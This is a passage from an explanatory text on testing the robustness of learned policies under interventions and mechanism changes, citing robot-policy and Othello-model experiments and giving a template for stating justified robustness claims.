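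Jiang and colleagues do not claim that any of this causes the failure. To show causation, researchers would have to alter the internal representation and check whether the action changes accordingly. Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited it, the predicted moves changed to match.

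What counts as robust depends on the scoring rule, so a tester has to decide before the test whether a good policy should ignore the changed variable or respond to it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in LIBERO-Object instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6 percent of attempts. That score would be excellent if the nouns were a shortcut variable, but here the insensitivity is a defect because the nouns are supposed to specify what the robot should pick up.

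The repair also depends on why the policy failed. A policy that lacks necessary information may need a better sensor or more varied inputs. If it has the information but doesn't act on it, training has to include situations where acting on it makes a difference, such as the same scene with several different instructions.

### Wording a justified claim

A claim about robustness should name the policy, the variable, the kind of shift, its range and duration, the reference score and the margin. One sentence can hold all seven:

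> [Policy], run without further training, stays within [margin] of [reference score] when [variable] undergoes [kind of shift] over [range] for [duration].

For the linear task, two claims of this form are true:

- The policy with $b = 0.4$, run without further training, stays within 0.5 of the best policy's return of 19.80 when a hard intervention fixes the signal at any constant from −0.2 to 0.2 for the whole episode.
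- The same policy stays within 0.5 of 19.80 when a mechanism change turns the signal into $kX_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}$, with any $k$ from −1 to 1, for the whole episode.

The largest regrets are 0.39 and 0.44, so both claims would be false with a margin of 0.3. The first claim would also be false if its range extended to 0.8, unless the signal stuck at 0.8 for only one step.

These claims can cover a continuous range because the equations show where the largest loss occurs. For a learned policy, the tester should list the values tested instead of the interval between them. If the claim is about an algorithm, it should refer to a number of separately trained policies instead of a single policy.

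Caron and colleagues' results support narrower claims. For example, when a hard intervention fixed the signal at 0 for the whole episode, their causal agent's return stayed within 0.1 of its training average without further training.
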